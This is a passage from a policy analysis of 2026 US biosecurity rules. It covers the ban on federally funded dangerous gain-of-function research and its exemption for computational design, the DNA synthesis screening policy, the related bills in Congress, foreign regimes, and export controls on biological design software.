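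Guidance from 2017 added a separate review for potential pandemic pathogens, and in May 2024 the White House merged it with the earlier policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, although the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long pressed for tighter control of this research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times.

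The 2024 policy also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee in silico research that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a new agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, whoever funded the research.

That policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might be DGOF. OSTP took more than 14 months to issue the replacement, which is dated 20 July 2026, came out on 28 July, and supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents.

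### What the ban covers

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is 12 pages long. Research is DGOF if it involves a biological agent, could have "significant negative societal consequences", and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it
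3. making it resist drugs and other useful interventions, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Creating mirror organisms also counts as making an agent more harmful, according to a footnote. Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that life normally uses.

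The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the list of agents and replaces extra scrutiny with a ban. Cobb (2026) describes the change as a move to a risk-based approach centred on the potential consequences of research in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of research societies.

Dropping the list makes the definition very wide. A biological agent now includes any microorganism that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism". Bacteriophages kill bacteria, so they seem to qualify, and a laboratory that adapts one to attack a new strain is changing its host range, even if the aim is to treat infections. The ban doesn't cover that project only because nobody expects it to do significant harm to society. Whether a project is banned therefore depends mostly on the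 condition about societal consequences, and its examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions or losses in farm trade, are broad.

The policy sorts research into four categories:

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Allowed after outside review finds that it is not DGOF |
| Research involving countries, institutions or people "of concern" | Prohibited |
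| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

DGOF and potential DGOF differ in how likely the bad outcome is. DGOF carries a "substantial risk" of it, a term the policy does not define. Potential DGOF is research where experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A 5% chance is surely non-trivial, and if the outcome were a serious outbreak, many people would also call the risk substantial.

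Before applying to do potential DGOF research, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering the proposal, they also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, which serves all federal agencies and should make a recommendation within 90 days. Under the policy's definitions, such a plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research", although the panel exists partly to let some potential DGOF research go ahead. Presumably the drafters meant that researchers must change the experiment until the danger is gone.

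Applicants for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether their project meets either definition, and an official at their institution must certify the application. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher whose work turns out to be possible DGOF must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

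A dishonest "no" on the form could also become a fraud case, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's analysis. Agencies must write into their awards that compliance is material to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who knowingly bill it on false pretences.

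### The computational clause

The policy applies when a proposal "includes plans to create or modify a biological agent" that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF, even if the agent came out of in silico research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Under the policy, such research may include developing models and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

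A laboratory may therefore use federal money to design a new form of a pathogen, so long as nobody plans to make it. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause the same way. A plan to make something triggers the policy, and a sentence in a grant application is enough. This trigger comes slightly earlier than the physical ones in most other laws.

The duties to evaluate research and to attest apply to all life sciences research, including research the policy does not prohibit. The U.S. Government defines life sciences research to include bioinformatics and every other method used in biology. The National Institutes of Health's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also describes the new review and reporting requirements as applying to all life sciences research. A team that only trains models still has to compare its project with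 the definitions and sign the attestation form.

It is unclear how much that review involves. DGOF is research "with a biological agent", and people who handle only files are not obviously working with one. If they are not, the team answers "no" and the outside panel never sees the project. The clause would then be nearly pointless, though, because computational work could not have met the definition in the first place. Perhaps the drafters thought it could, and lifted the ban but kept the review. But the panel's task is to make sure that a project is not DGOF, so it would have little to decide about a project the ban does not cover anyway. The first reading seems more likely, and the clause may be there simply to reassure people who build models.

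The word "purely" will also cause problems, because many teams improve a model by making some of its designs, testing them and training on the results. A project that makes and tests altered pathogens to collect training data is not purely computational, so the policy can apply to it. Covering such projects could matter more than the clause itself, since the National Academies committee thought a lack of data was one of the main obstacles to the most dangerous kinds of model.

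The policy's treatment of information is also puzzling. Researchers must consider "informational" risks, and the harm to society that makes research DGOF can include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. A published design for a dangerous agent is a clear example, yet the clause does not restrict producing one. Institutions that take federal money must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security. That duty appears in a paragraph mostly about privately funded work, and it could be read to cover a model's weights or a list of designs, though the paragraph mentions neither.

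Most of the seven outcomes compare an agent with what it was before, so they are hard to apply to a design with no natural parent. But the footnote on mirror organisms suggests that the drafters wanted to include entirely new agents. Toxic small molecules like those in the 2022 demonstration mostly fall outside the policy, even if somebody makes them, because the definition of a biological agent covers microbes, infectious material, their components and "biologically derived toxins".

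The exception for entities of concern depends mainly on where the research is done and who does it, rather than on how dangerous a model is. Federal money may not support any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. A harmless protein model built in a country of concern therefore cannot get a federal grant, even though a more worrying model built in Boston can.

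For everything else, the policy has OSTP convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy sets no deadline for the group, names no members, gives it no power over any project, and does not require it to publish. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* overstates the group's role by describing it as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. Federal policy on the models themselves has gone from encouraging institutions to oversee the dangerous ones to having officials watch the field.

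### Training a model, making a design, and doing both privately

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to train a model on viral proteins so that vaccine developers can anticipate new variants. The team evaluates the project, attests that it is not DGOF, and takes the required annual training. An auditor might look at the team's form. But nobody has to find out what the finished model can do, and the policy sets no specific condition on releasing the model.

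Now the same team wants to make one of the model's designs. If the design is a fragment of a viral protein for use in a vaccine, it cannot infect anyone, so the answer on the form is still "no". If it is a whole virus that existing vaccines might not stop, the proposal falls under the policy, no matter how the team designed the virus.

If the researchers set out to make a virus that evades vaccines, and its escape from the laboratory could do significant harm, the project is DGOF even if its purpose is to test better vaccines. The definition covers any such project that "seeks" this result. A footnote states that benefits for medical countermeasures "should be weighed", but the ban has no exception for them, so it is unclear where the weighing would happen. If vaccine evasion is a realistic possibility but not the aim, the proposal goes to the outside panel. The team's DNA purchases would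 also have to follow the screening policy that the White House issued in November under the same executive order.

The researchers could avoid all this by deleting the laboratory work from the proposal. They would keep the design and could probably publish it.

The policy does not bind a self-funded company at either stage if the company neither receives nor seeks federal life sciences money. The U.S. Government "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funding and contracts. A company with no interest in federal money can ignore this warning. Other laws might still apply to the making step, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and the only enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program,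 which covers a limited list of agents and toxins.

The same design, made in the same way, might be impossible to fund at a university but not covered by this policy in a private laboratory. The policy acknowledges in its first footnote that stopping all DGOF research will require a statute, and it assigns the question of privately funded work to another interagency working group.

### Private work at institutions that take federal money

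The policy applies more broadly to institutions that take some federal life sciences money, as many companies and nearly all research universities do. Its definition of "research institution" includes corporations. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which had NIH grants supporting its software, would have counted as a research institution if the policy had existed when the company held those grants.

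Such an institution must evaluate all its life sciences research, including projects funded by a foundation, a company or the institution itself. It must have a way to identify DGOF and potential DGOF, and report what it finds to its main federal funder every year. Funders treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate and include the results in annual reports to the White House. Baer considers this institution-wide reach one of the policy's most consequential features.

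The policy prohibits only federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Institutions must report privately funded projects, but the policy only encourages them to develop plans to prevent and stop DGOF. Read literally, it would allow a university to host privately funded DGOF research as long as the university reported it each year. Few would try this, given how much federal money they would risk.

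The reports will probably contain almost nothing about design tools, because they cover only DGOF and potential DGOF, and design work that stays on a computer is probably neither. The boundaries of an institution are also uncertain. Baer lists joint ventures, contract research organisations and separately incorporated foundations among the cases that need clarification. A university laboratory's spin-off company, with its own investors and no grants, may well be outside the institution, and biological designs often leave universities through such companies.

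### The official reasons and the complaints

ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, makes the fullest official case for the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It says the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard, makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable, and should restore public trust. It adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. In a newspaper article quoted by Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everybody in biomedical research must assess risks, and those who assess them will be held accountable. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he described the ban on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as the first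 explicit one.

The policy gives no reason for exempting computational work. One possible reason is that fear of laboratory accidents drove much of the policy, and a computer file cannot escape from a laboratory and infect anyone. Another is that the administration is promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025.

Many scientists dispute that the standard is clear. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps prevent illness. Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant, asked in Infection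 Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) which gap another oversight committee would fill.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also objects, in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. That article, a translated Science report republished on the Chinese site Huxiu, also reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and some studied only antibodies and used no pathogen.

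That record makes the complaint about breadth hard to dismiss. The suspensions came under the executive order, not the finished policy, but the policy largely keeps the order's wording. The claim that the country will be less prepared for an outbreak is a prediction, and much depends on how the outside panel acts. Even Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules and liked the 2024 ones, told Reardon that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

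Others think the rules do too little. Before the policy came out, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argued that the executive order left more to be done. It backed a bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters that a Senate committee had passed 11 to 2. In Asia Times, a data scientist who studies genomics and biosecurity argued that regulation in general had fallen behind what AI can do in biology, but did not discuss this policy.

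The criticism that the policy is too narrow has force when applied to its computational clause. The usual argument for leaving design tools unregulated is that the law can act when somebody makes the molecule. Under this policy, it acts at that point only if the maker takes federal money, and a person who downloads a university's model may not. Federal grants are also one of the few means of influencing academic model builders, and the clause makes little use of them.

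Extending this ban to software, however, would be a bad idea. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a general protein model has a "substantial risk" of making an agent more harmful, and because they could lose five years of funding, many would stop working on viruses. A requirement to assess and report on dangerous models, without a ban, would avoid most of this problem. It would also build on the 2024 policy, which already encouraged institutions to oversee such models.

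### Guidance since July

The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for filling these gaps, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. Baer uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November 2026. By her calculation, the outside panel was due on 18 October, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and training.

NIH had not issued its guidance on the July policy by the middle of November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring the agencies. NIH issued instructions for the separate DNA screening policy on 13 November, eight days after the White House released that policy. In the meantime, universities are relying on the text of the July policy, and UCLA (2026) told its researchers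 that, as issued, it applies to all biological agents.

NIH has also proposed a separate biosafety policy that would replace its rules for research on genetically modified material. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), it would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings" involving known or potential biohazards, so it is unlikely to cover modelling work either. The comment period closed on 19 October.

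The executive order's suspension lasts until both the guidance and the outside panel are in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025, including the tuberculosis studies, stay paused until then.

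## DNA orders and the US screening policy of November 2026

A laboratory that wants to make a protein designed on a computer usually sends the sequence to a company that manufactures DNA. Until then, the design is a file that nobody outside the laboratory needs to have seen. The company can ask what the sequence is and who wants it, so people who doubt that governments can regulate design tools consider this step especially important.

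On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening DNA orders, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA. The policy comes under the same executive order as the July ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, and like the ban it works through federal funding.

### What a supplier checks

In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the ordered sequence and the customer. It compares the sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match is a reason to examine the customer more closely, but it proves little by itself, because a vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus.

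A checklist from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists what suppliers had to do under an earlier federal framework, published in 2024. They had to screen purchase orders for sequences of concern, verify that customers who ordered such sequences were legitimate, and report orders that looked illegitimate. They also had to keep records, protect their own data and declare that they were following the framework. The records are mostly useful after the sale, when investigators can use them to trace material that turns up where it shouldn't.

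The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) justifies screening on the grounds that synthesis has "removed the need to directly access the naturally occurring agents". Laws about who may keep a dangerous microbe therefore protect less than they used to.

Screening DNA orders is attractive because the check doesn't depend on the design tool. The supplier looks at the sequence ordered, whether the customer copied it from a public database or generated it with ESM3. Nobody has to decide whether a model is general-purpose, add up its training compute or work out what its maker intended. The check also applies to designs from open models, but small molecules have no equivalent. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security,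 reports that AI-designed sequences can be harder for screening software to recognise and that developers are updating the software to deal with them.

### From voluntary checks to a funding condition

Companies first screened DNA orders by choice. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, which showed that the technology could be used for harm, and in the mid-2000s private groups wrote screening software for gene synthesis companies, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. HHS then issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which was also voluntary. The 2023 guidance recommended expanding screening, as methods improve, beyond regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic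 Acid Screening* explains that the 2023 guidance also asked the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, to check sequences and customers.

The first binding version of the screening policy came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a special compute threshold for biological models and also called for action on synthetic DNA. The order led to White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House presented as a way to manage the risks of AI. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who took federal life sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

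Rutgers University told its staff that suppliers had to comply with the framework from 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

### What the November policy requires

Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding, and anyone they pass the money to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. The fullest public account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation that wants screening to become mandatory for all suppliers.

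To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that DNA makers, equipment manufacturers and outside vendors can meet these requirements jointly. A small DNA company could presumably hire a specialist to do its screening. The health department, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of suppliers that qualify.

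A nucleotide is one letter of the DNA or RNA code, and three letters specify one amino acid, so 50 nucleotides code for about 16 amino acids. The glowing protein that ESM3 designed has 229 amino acids, so an order for its gene would be nearly 700 letters long, well above the threshold.

The new policy differs from the 2024 framework mainly in who vouches for the supplier:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
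|---|---|---|
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| How a supplier qualifies | Its own statement | A place on a government list, with a screener that NIST has verified |
| Who tests the screening | Nobody in government | NIST |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers, and screeners directly |
| How long records last | At least three years | At least eight years |
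| Benchtop synthesizers | Conditions on sale | Conditions on sale and on each job the machine runs |

The 2024 framework was already due to make the drop from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026, so this change is smaller than it looks. The move from relying on suppliers' own statements to outside testing matters more. Under the 2024 framework, companies that screened badly could post the same statement on their websites as companies that screened well, and a university buyer had no way to tell them apart. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary. NIST was already working on the subject, as its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* shows, but these duties are much heavier.

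Suppliers used to decide alone what to report. Under the new policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve. The usefulness of these reports will depend on what counts as a flagged order. If every match counts, the FBI will receive many reports about vaccine research. NIST is supposed to standardise the timing and procedures for reporting.

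Benchtop synthesizers needed their own rule because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it, so no supplier sees the sequence. The policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A machine may run offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. These requirements apply only to machines sold from now on. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for machines already in laboratories, but does not require them to.

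### Penalties and the timetable

The penalties are much the same as in the July policy, including the link to the False Claims Act and the loss of federal funding for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to stop letting individual laboratories order DNA themselves. At present, a graduate student with a purchasing card can often buy it in a few minutes.

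None of this applies in practice yet. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program, the policy replaces the 2024 framework but will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance only once it is fully in place. The voluntary guidance therefore still matters until the procurement deadlines arrive.

The steps also depend on one another, so a delay at NIST would delay everyone else. NIST must write the standards before it can verify a screener, a supplier must use a verified screener before it can join the list, and a university cannot buy from listed suppliers until there is a list. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, who doubts that the money is certain and points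 out that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time. The record so far is not encouraging, since the policy came out more than a year late and NIH missed the deadline for guidance on the July policy.

### Whom the policy binds

Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses ESM3 to design a new glowing protein for marking cells. The November policy applies only when the team orders the gene, which has to come from a listed supplier. The supplier passes the sequence to its screener, verifies the customer, ships the DNA and keeps the record for at least eight years. None of the duties that NTI and CITI Program describe depends on how the team designed the sequence, so the supplier has no reason to ask about ESM3.

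A start-up with private investors that designs the same protein can buy the DNA from any supplier. The supplier may well screen the order anyway, because a company that also sells to universities may find it simpler to treat all customers alike, but nothing requires it to screen.

In both cases the developer of ESM3 has no part in the transaction. This is how the duties fall:

| Who | What the November policy requires |
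|---|---|
| A laboratory with federal life sciences funding | Buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from listed suppliers |
| A company working as a subrecipient on a federal grant | The same |
| A supplier that sells to either | Meet the conditions for the list, or lose those customers |
| A supplier with only private customers | Nothing |
| A privately funded company, laboratory or individual | Nothing |
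| The developer of a design tool | Nothing, unless it takes federal life sciences money and buys DNA itself |

The policy does not compel suppliers either, because a company can ignore it if it gives up the federally funded market. NTI and CITI Program both describe the buyer's duty as applying to the recipient of federal money, not to a particular grant, so a university that receives such money should probably use listed suppliers even for a project that a charity pays for.

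The November policy covers some designs that the July policy's computational clause does not, because if a federally funded laboratory later ordered the DNA for one, the order would be screened. But both policies depend on federal funding, so neither applies when a privately funded buyer in the United States places the same order.

### How far the market might extend it

The White House seems to have hoped that screening would spread beyond the buyers it can bind. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI dismisses this as an aspiration because it comes with no enforcement mechanism or detail.

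Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful. He told *Science* that he would like the policy to push DNA companies to screen all their customers, and that it deserves credit because it will make DNA harder to misuse. His hope seems reasonable for suppliers with many university customers, since they have to build a screening system anyway, and a separate, unscreened line for private buyers would add risk with little benefit.

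The incentive is much weaker for a supplier that sells only to private customers. Screening costs money and slows some orders, and a rival that skips it can charge less. The government acknowledges in the policy's preamble that responsible companies have had to compete with others that leave out safeguards. NTI is probably right that a funding rule "can narrow that gap but can't close it". However, there is no public figure for how much synthetic DNA goes to buyers without federal money, so nobody outside the industry can say how big the remaining gap is.

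Sentinel Bio's goals give a rough sense of how much screening still has to improve. It wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

### Supporters and critics

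Almost everyone quoted on the policy thinks it is an improvement, but they disagree about how much of one. Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. In a post, Joshua and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio call the policy "a big step" but note that it does not settle every open problem. They would be expected to welcome it, since they have long funded work on screening. One of those colleagues, Tessa Alexanian, spent years building an open-source screening tool before joining Sentinel the day the policy came out.

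Esvelt's complaints are partly practical. He thinks some key terms are still vague and expects a heavy new workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. Those officers will also have to carry out the July policy, with its committees, training and attestations, at about the same time.

Gigi Gronvall, a critic of the July policy, is less critical of the November one. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and she would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that help whether a pandemic starts in nature or in a laboratory. Screening and vaccines do not really compete for the same money, because suppliers pay for much of the screening. But she has a point about attention, because politicians can cite a rule about DNA orders as proof that they have dealt with biosecurity, even though it protects nobody from a natural outbreak.

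Sentinel has championed synthesis screening for years, but it writes in its own post that changing technology could make screening less robust than it once hoped, in which case it would put less effort into it. For now, Sentinel is adding to that work with a new programme that will look at other physical points in the supply chain, including contract research organisations, automated laboratories and live pathogens. This fits the view that governments should regulate physical steps, but it also suggests that screening DNA orders alone will not be enough.

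*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar division. Its chapter on prevention gives separate recommendations for biological AI tools, for biological data, and for DNA screening together with laboratory regulation. If DNA screening could fully replace rules on the tools, the other two sets of recommendations would be unnecessary.

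### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026, five months before the policy came out, a group of scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for stronger measures, with mandatory screening and recordkeeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

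The signatures from companies that make synthetic DNA are better evidence that the idea is workable than those from AI executives, which attracted more attention. The DNA makers would have to do the screening, and they know how it affects their prices and delivery times. However, they also have an interest in the law, because companies that already screen gain when cheaper rivals are forced to do the same.

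Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would write screening into law. NTI thinks each has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. The version NTI prefers would apply to every DNA provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer receives federal money. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test and verify the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

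NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

There is a good case for a statute even apart from coverage. The November policy is an executive document that a later administration can rewrite, and the fate of the 2024 framework shows how quickly that can happen. Suppliers are more likely to invest in the software and staff they need to comply if they expect the rules to last. A statute would be less flexible, because the White House can revise its own policy whenever it likes, while amending a law can take years and the technology is moving quickly. Having Commerce write the details and review them often is a sensible way to address this.

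Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the idea's political momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support for legal requirements and recent biosecurity incidents. The obstacles she names are gridlock in Congress, the need for the law to keep up with the technology, and the danger of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulatory capture deserves more attention than it usually gets, because some of the companies asking for this law would have to comply with it. Requirements that a large supplier can easily meet could shut out new suppliers, which would make DNA more expensive for everybody.

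Even the broadest version of the bill that NTI describes would place no duty on developers of design tools. It would make the "build" step harder to carry out unobserved but would not change the design step.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand

Gronvall is also concerned that the American policy applies only in the United States, while DNA is easy to ship. Hopkins thinks access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American universities will have to meet American conditions. Both can be right, since the incentive should be strong for companies that export to the United States and weak for those whose customers are elsewhere. The latter have no more reason to comply than an American supplier with only private buyers.

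Hopkins also recommends aligning American requirements with international ISO standards, which would let a supplier satisfy several governments with one system. She discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The British government published guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. Compliance is voluntary, which makes it more like the American guidance of 2010 and 2023 than the November policy.

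The European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further than the American policy. As a regulation, it would bind suppliers directly, regardless of who funds the buyer, so it could cover the private customers that the American policy leaves out. The Parliament and the Council have not adopted it.

Qureshi and colleagues suggested using the EU's Biotech Act to cover models like ESM3 as well. That would require separate provisions, because a duty to screen DNA orders applies to the seller, and developers of protein models normally don't sell DNA.

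The Biological Weapons Convention also gives countries a reason to act, because it obliges its members to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons. It lets them choose how. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and Berman, 2026) discusses screening as one option, alongside other domestic controls and export controls.

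## Export controls and chemical weapons lists

Checks on DNA orders do not cover small molecules. For these, governments rely mainly on export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad, and on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans poisons made as weapons. Both apply to private companies whether or not they take public money, unlike the American rules on gain-of-function research and DNA purchases.

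### How control lists work

An export control list is a catalogue of goods, software and technology that could serve a weapons programme. Anyone sending a listed item abroad has to check whether the destination requires a licence. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so emailing instructions abroad can be an export. Under US law, sharing them with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also be an export.

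Many governments agree on their export control lists together, because buyers could shop around if every country wrote its own. For chemical and biological weapons, they do this in the Australia Group, which has 42 participating countries plus the European Union, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *BIS Issues Final Rule Expanding Controls on Export of Biotechnology Software* (2021). The group keeps common lists of chemicals, biological agents, and related equipment, software and technology. Ekins addressed the group in 2022.

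These common lists have no legal force until the participants copy them into their own rules. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this in the Commerce Control List. The EU does it in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, its dual-use export law, which binds exporters in every member state. Copying can take a while. In December 2024, BIS added controls on certain automated machines for making peptides (short protein chains) to carry out decisions from the group's 2023 and 2024 meetings (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule*, 2024).

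### The entries closest to a design tool

Most entries describe physical things, such as a toxin or a fermenter of a certain size. The entry closest to a molecular design tool covers machines that make DNA. The Australia Group lists automated machines designed to make continuous strands of DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5%, and software designed for those machines that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". BIS added this software to the US list in October 2021 as entry 2D352.

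According to International Trade Insights' *BIS Imposes New Export Restrictions on Software for Biological Equipment* (2021), software matches the entry only if it is designed for a listed machine and can design and build working genetic elements. A general molecule generator meets neither condition, since it runs on an ordinary computer and cannot build anything. ESM3 comes slightly closer because its proteins can be translated into DNA sequences, but its developer did not design it for a synthesizer. The best match would be a single package that takes a goal from the user, designs a gene and runs the machine that makes it.

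Export controls can cover a tool's output even when they don't cover the tool. Information required to produce a listed toxin is controlled technology, whether it came from a chemist or a program. But a newly invented compound is usually not on any list, so instructions for making it are usually uncontrolled.

Governments could add molecule generators to the lists, but they would struggle to write the entry. Control lists use specifications that an exporter can check, such as the length of DNA a machine can make. An entry for "software that proposes new molecules" would cover much of the drug industry's software. A narrower entry for software that proposes dangerous molecules would need an agreed way to measure danger, and no government has one.

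### Published software and fundamental research

The US regulations exclude published software and technology. Software or technology counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The regulations also exclude what comes out of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, provided the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons.

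The EU list has similar exemptions for software and technology in the public domain and for basic scientific research. Its definition of basic research excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. A model built to find drugs might not count as basic research, but it would still be in the public domain if its developers posted it for anyone to download.

A university laboratory that posts a protein model's weights online needs no export licence, even if somebody in a hostile country downloads them the same day, because published software is not subject to the regulations. A company that sells the same model to a few foreign customers is exporting software that is subject to them, although it will rarely need a licence because no entry on the control list covers the model. The law therefore controls the most widely available tools least, usually on the grounds that controlling something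 anybody can already get is futile and that scientists need to publish. Both points are reasonable, but a developer whose licence terms forbid users to pass the weights on may not have "published" them in the legal sense.

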